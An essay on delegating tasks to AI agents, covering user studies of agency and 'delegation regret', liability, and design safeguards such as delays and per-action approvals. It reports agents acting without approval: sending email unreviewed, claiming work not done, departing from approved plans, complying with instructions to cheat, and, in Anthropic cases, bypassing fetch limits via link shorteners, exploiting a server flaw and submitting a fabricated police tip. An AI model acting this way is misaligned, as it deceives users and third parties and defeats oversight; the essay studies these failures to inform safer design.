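When she uses the robot arm, her brain signals influence it throughout the reach, and she can see where it is going. She gave the agent a six-word instruction, and it worked while she slept. Many sequences of steps would have satisfied that instruction, and the agent picked one. The arm's software also chose a path, but only through the space above a table, whereas the agent emailed other people, who thought the emails were from her.

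An assisted reach takes a few seconds, but AI agents can work for much longer. Anthropic analysed how people used its programming agent, Claude Code, around the start of 2026. The typical stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. Some agents now work for days.

Authorship is in one respect easier to judge when a person delegates to an AI agent. When a decoder misreads a brain signal, nobody can be sure what the user attempted, whereas an instruction to an agent is recorded word for word, which leaves little doubt about what the user asked for. There is still considerable doubt about what the instruction allowed the agent to do.

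### Does giving an instruction feel like acting?

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) ran two online experiments in which people pressed a key and a computer responded. They based the first on an earlier experiment with pairs of people, in which a leader's key press prompted a follower to press another key. The leaders had shown intentional binding for the follower's action but not for its result.

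In the computer version, the key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice announced a direction and a square moved that way. The 35 people analysed showed binding for the beep but not for the voice or the square's movement.

The second experiment was closer to giving a real instruction. The 47 people analysed played a game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost points. In some trials they pressed an arrow key, the voice repeated the direction, and the ghost moved that way. In others they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random. They judged the gap between their key press and the voice to be about 42 milliseconds shorter than expected, and the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement to be about 31 milliseconds longer. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the outcome.

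However, when asked how much they had caused the ghost to move, people mostly said they had caused it if they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they had not if they had pressed the spacebar. This suggests that a person can judge that she caused an outcome without having felt that she did.

The evidence about the feeling is weak. The researchers adjusted people's errors for the true length of each gap before analysing them. Adjusted errors average roughly zero across an experiment, so if one gap comes out too short, the other must come out too long. The researchers say that the unadjusted errors showed a similar pattern. But without passive key presses for comparison, they can show only that people perceived the two gaps differently, not that binding occurred for one and was absent for the other. The gaps also differed in kind, since the first ran from the person's own key press to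 a sound and the second from the sound to something seen.

The ratings are more convincing, but they can't show whether people also claim the result when they give a specific instruction and it turns out badly. People who could choose a direction went for the points 99% of the time, and the researchers dropped the few trials in which they didn't, so every specific instruction in the analysis had a good outcome.

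The "computer" also differed from an AI agent because it repeated the person's choice or picked at random. An agent given a vague instruction tries to find a sensible way to carry it out. The woman might feel more responsible for the repair than the players felt for a random move, because she chose an agent she expected to do the job well.

Didion and colleagues recommend that designers prompt people to reflect on what they have instructed a computer to do, because people won't take responsibility intuitively. This advice doesn't depend on the binding results. When the physiotherapist calls to ask what happened, the woman's considered judgement will matter more than what she felt while typing.

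### When the result is good but nobody approved the act

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish that it would ask first |
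|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without showing it to them, although most thought the text was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", or regret that the agent acted without authorization, even if it did the job well.

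The students had been told to have the agent send the email. One of them acknowledged this but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review, since there might have been something to add or leave out. On Maslen and Rainey's account of synthetic speech, the email could count as the student's own, because the student would endorse it on reflection. But the students wanted to endorse it before the professor read it.

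The study is small, and Pochampally and colleagues inferred regret from students' comments and their wish to be asked first instead of measuring it. The email also got the lowest success rating, so some of the distrust may have been about quality. Pochampally and colleagues think students reacted to an act that they couldn't undo and that somebody else would see, but they accept that the email differed from the other tasks in several ways. Choosing the right assignment file was meant to be the highest-stakes task, yet few students wanted the agent to ask first, probably because it only named a file and left the submitting to them.

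Smaller surprises also bothered people. Eight students remarked that the agent had saved the two-day plan as a file without mentioning it, even though the file was useful and easy to delete.

People don't always do what they say they want. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students managed the users and posts of a practice website, 50 of them with an AI assistant available. Those 50 were no less likely to hand over risky operations, such as deleting a user, than harmless ones, such as looking something up. About half of the variation in how much they used the assistant came from differences between people, some of whom may simply like delegating. But the students had little reason to be careful, since deleting an invented user has no consequences, so the result may not hold for real accounts.

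In a larger survey for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would want it to do. Each person judged nine scenarios from a set of 45. In 15% of answers they wanted the AI to do the whole task, and in 16% they wanted it to do nothing. People were most likely to want to hand over everything in communication (25%) and nothing in emotional support (32%).

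Communication was among the most readily delegated areas in the survey, but an email caused the most trouble in the experiment. These findings can both be true because the students had just watched an agent send something under a student's name, while the survey's respondents were imagining a convenience. Many respondents also set conditions on what they wanted. One wanted the AI to arrange appointments but to ask "for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of the open answers explicitly kept a right to review or decide, but people may take such a right for granted until an agent ignores it.

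### The failures people expect to miss

Users can object only to the failures they notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from eight Reddit communities into 23 kinds of failure, then asked 73 experienced users to read scenarios of these failures and rate how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. The more serious participants thought a failure was, the harder they expected it to be to notice (ρ = −0.61, where −1 would mean that the rankings for seriousness and ease of noticing were exactly reversed). They rated bypassing security controls among the most serious failures, at 4.2 out of 5, and asking for unnecessary permission among the least serious, at 1.9.

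These are opinions about written scenarios, so they don't show which failures people would actually miss. People may also rate a failure as serious partly because it sounds hidden. Those who had experienced a failure thought it less serious and easier to notice than those who could only imagine it. Experience may correct exaggerated fears, but the difference could also reflect selection, because people can't report failures they never noticed.

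Some of the failures undermine users' attempts to check on the agent. In about one in ten of the failures that the researchers extracted from Reddit, an agent reported doing something it hadn't done. One agent said it had updated 15 files when it had updated 14. In a similar share of the failures, an agent departed from a plan, sometimes one that the user had approved. If the woman reads that her repair is booked, she knows only what the agent wrote, whereas a user of a robot arm can see whether it is holding the cup.

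### Asking for a result without saying how

An instruction can be vague because the user hasn't thought about the details, or because she would prefer not to. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied the second possibility. People saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each spot they reported, so they could earn more by lying. The rolls added up to 35, and reporting a six every time would have brought in 60 cents. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it, in one of three ways:

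| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | People who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| They set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to state the lie explicitly. Köbis and colleagues argue that turning a dial towards profit makes cheating morally easier, because people can get the money without telling the machine to lie. The results were much the same in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate at all.

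The dial may exaggerate the effect. It had seven settings, and only the one at the end marked "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so a person who picked a middle setting without much thought counted as a partial cheat. The idea that people cheated because it felt less like lying is plausible but unconfirmed, since the researchers asked about moral emotions and found no clear pattern. Even writing out the rules made people less honest than reporting for themselves. The researchers had not expected this, and vagueness can't explain it.

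People usually instruct agents in ordinary language, and the results were milder with such instructions. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of them, and for no more from the machine than from the human. In a later experiment, people could underreport taxable earnings. They intended machines to declare 83% of the earnings and human agents 85%, a reliable but small difference.

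Human and machine agents differed more in how often they complied. When told to cheat fully, people acting as agents complied in only about 25% to 40% of cases, even though they lost money by refusing, while the machines complied in roughly 60% to 95%. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the rates for current models could be quite different. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on most of them. Adding a ban on the specific lie at the end of the user's instructions worked best.

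A human assistant can therefore act as an override that the user never asked for. If the woman told a friend to get the wheelchair fixed whatever it took, the friend might refuse to claim that the repair was a medical emergency. An AI agent that accepts the instruction removes this check, and she may never learn about the lie.

### Permission prompts, and agents that go round them

By default, Claude Code asks users before it takes actions such as changing files, but they can switch this off. New users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The share is over 40% for users with 750 sessions, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%.

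Experienced users approve less and interrupt more, so they seem to be watching the agent instead of confirming each step. This is sensible if they have learned where the agent goes wrong. But people who distrust an agent tend to give up on it before their 750th session, and their leaving may explain part of the shift. Nearly everyone in this data was programming, where a user can usually reverse a bad change.

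Resilient Cyber also reports that people approve 93% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless. Suppose 5 in every 100 requests are bad. A careful user might refuse all 5 and 2 harmless ones. A user who reads nothing and refuses 7 at random would, on average, let through more than 4 of the 5 bad ones. Both would approve 93% of requests. To tell them apart, a company would need to know which requests were bad.

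Refusing a request also works only if the agent then stops. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things nobody at the company had intended. It ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data behind a fee or an access token. When a tool for fetching web pages had limits, it used link-shortening services to get around them. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world effects and that it has notified the agencies.

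A homicide tip that an AI model sent to a police department is the clearest example of an act without an author. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and described having seen someone who matched a description, which it can't have done. It left the form's name and contact fields blank. Nobody at Anthropic had wanted to send a tip.

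These cases come from Anthropic's testing and internal use, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one. They do show that an agent blocked by a restriction may look for a way around it. This kind of failure has no counterpart in the robot arms, which keep moving along their path if they miss a stop command.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

People who delegate actions to an AI agent may not be able to avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In an early ruling on this argument, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected it in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars. The chatbot only gave information,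 but the tribunal's reasoning would apply at least as well to a system that makes a booking.

A California statute has applied a similar principle since January 2026. People who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the woman couldn't use that defense if her physiotherapist sued her. She could still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

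She probably also owes the repair shop whatever the agent agreed to pay. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. The act lets people avoid being bound by a mistake they made while dealing with another party's automated system, if that system gave them no chance to correct it. It doesn't plainly cover mistakes their own agents make.

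Recovering the money from the agent's developer would be harder. The European Union's new product liability rules cover injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. She might have a claim if an agent deleted her family photographs, but not if it paid for the wrong repair. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew them in 2025. In the United States, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for defective design.

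For now, the person whose account an agent used tends to bear the cost of its everyday mistakes. A cancellation fee is tolerable, but the risk of larger losses is a reason to give an agent a payment card with a low limit instead of access to a bank account.

### Do people claim whatever fits their goal?

Volunteers who saw a cursor go where they wanted usually said they had controlled it, even when the decoder had misread them. If the same held for AI agents, the woman would feel that she had arranged the repair because it was what she wanted.

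The evidence on instructions partly contradicts this. In the ghost game, the spacebar sometimes brought points by luck. Players mostly denied having caused this result, even though it fitted their goal as well as one they had chosen. Wheeler and colleagues also cite research in which people who published AI-written text reported less ownership of it. In both cases, getting the desired result was not enough, and people seem to want some part in how it came about. However, neither study used an agent that plans and carries out a long task.

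The volunteers could see the cursor, but the woman sees the agent's report. If the report is false, she may take credit for a repair that nobody booked. Designers should show her the shop's confirmation next to the report and list the agent's choices separately from hers. One of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents likewise wanted an agent that cancels subscriptions to "show [them] proof that it did". A user can also decide, before she reads the report, what would count as the job being done.

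### Does more help lower felt control?

People steering a robot arm felt less in control as the software did more of the steering, though people tracking a moving bar with a cursor barely noticed much stronger help. Results from ordinary software are similar to the robot-arm result. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a little computer help left people's sense of agency intact, but a lot of help reduced it, even when that help brought them closer to their goals. They also describe a similar finding from automated air traffic control.

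The evidence on agents fits a narrower claim, that people may feel a loss of control when an agent takes a decision they care about, however much work it does. The students let the agent plan two whole days and mostly didn't wish that it had asked first. They objected when it took one small step, sending the email, that they would have kept for themselves. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, 41% of answers gave the AI a lot of the task or all of it. Testing this claim would require separately varying the number of steps an agent takes and the kind of decisions it makes within one task, which none of these researchers did.

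Users of household robots kept their sense of agency when they had programmed the robot themselves, even though it then acted alone. An AI agent could offer something similar by letting its user set rules for each kind of action, such as searching without asking but always asking before it sends a message or makes a payment. Pochampally and colleagues also suggest this, but warn that people faced with too many settings may give up and allow everything. Dizon and colleagues found differences between people, which is a reason not to fix one level of autonomy for everybody. A short question at the start, such as "May I move other appointments?", would have taken the woman a few seconds to answer and left the decision to her.

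### Can the user stop an agent in time?

An override on a robot arm protects the user only if she notices a mistake and can send the stop signal before the hand arrives. The evidence on AI agents supports this and suggests that noticing and stopping a mistake is harder for people who use them. An agent may work all night, but its user can't use those hours to catch a mistake if she is asleep, and an email takes only an instant to send.

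Designers can create the time by delaying actions that are hard to undo. Suppose she looks at her phone every 30 minutes. If the agent sends emails at once, she can never stop one. If it holds each email for 10 minutes, she has a one in three chance of seeing it in time, and if it holds each for 30, she can always stop it. Overnight, the agent should hold the cancellation until morning. If waiting would lose the repair slot, it could instead make a booking that she can still cancel.

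Asking less often also helps. If the job takes 60 steps and she spends 10 seconds approving each, she will spend ten minutes clicking, mostly to approve web searches. Only four of the steps (the two emails, the deposit and the cancellation) reach other people or spend money. Answering four questions takes 40 seconds, and she is more likely to read them. Mittal and colleagues' participants gave unnecessary questions low ratings of seriousness, which suggests that designers should have agents ask when in doubt. However, each participant read about such questions only once, and the fiftieth might be more irritating and get less attention.

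A limit should also hold even if the agent doesn't respect it. Anthropic's cases suggest that telling an agent not to do something, or closing one route, may not be enough. The woman is safer if the agent works from an account that can't send messages without her, or if her bank refuses payments above a set amount, because the agent doesn't control those limits. She should also test the stop button on an unimportant job to find out whether it halts tasks already running.

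### Will the nearest human get the blame?

Onlookers blamed a nurse for a hospital AI's fatal mistake whether she had to authorize each of its decisions or only step in when necessary. That fits the idea of the moral crumple zone, but evidence on AI agents partly contradicts it. In the stories about an AI that hacked bank accounts, people blamed the AI more than a user who had only asked for money. They blamed the user more than the AI only when the user had ordered the hacking.

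The difference may be that the nurse was there to supervise, while the user had only set a goal. On this reading, the woman would get little blame for the cancelled physiotherapy if she had only asked for the repair, but much more if she had clicked "approve" on a plan that mentioned the cancellation in its ninth line. The click would make her look like a supervisor even if she never read that far. When one button approves twelve steps, the user makes little real decision about each. Designers who add approval steps should therefore list each consequential act on its own line, with its effect on other people, and keep a record of what the user saw.

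Leniency towards vague requests may encourage people to make them. People who ask only for results may get less blame, and the experiment with the dial suggests that they also find it easier to ask for dishonest results. An agent shouldn't help them stay vague. When a goal can be reached only by lying or breaking a rule, the agent should refuse or spell out what it would have to do, so that the user must either ask for that explicitly or drop the request.

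The people affected by an agent's action usually don't know any of this. The physiotherapist got a short cancellation message in the woman's name the day before the appointment, and will probably think she was inconsiderate. The agent could have signed the message as her assistant and included a way to reach her. The physiotherapist would then have known whom to ask, and the woman would have learned of the cancellation in time to reverse it.
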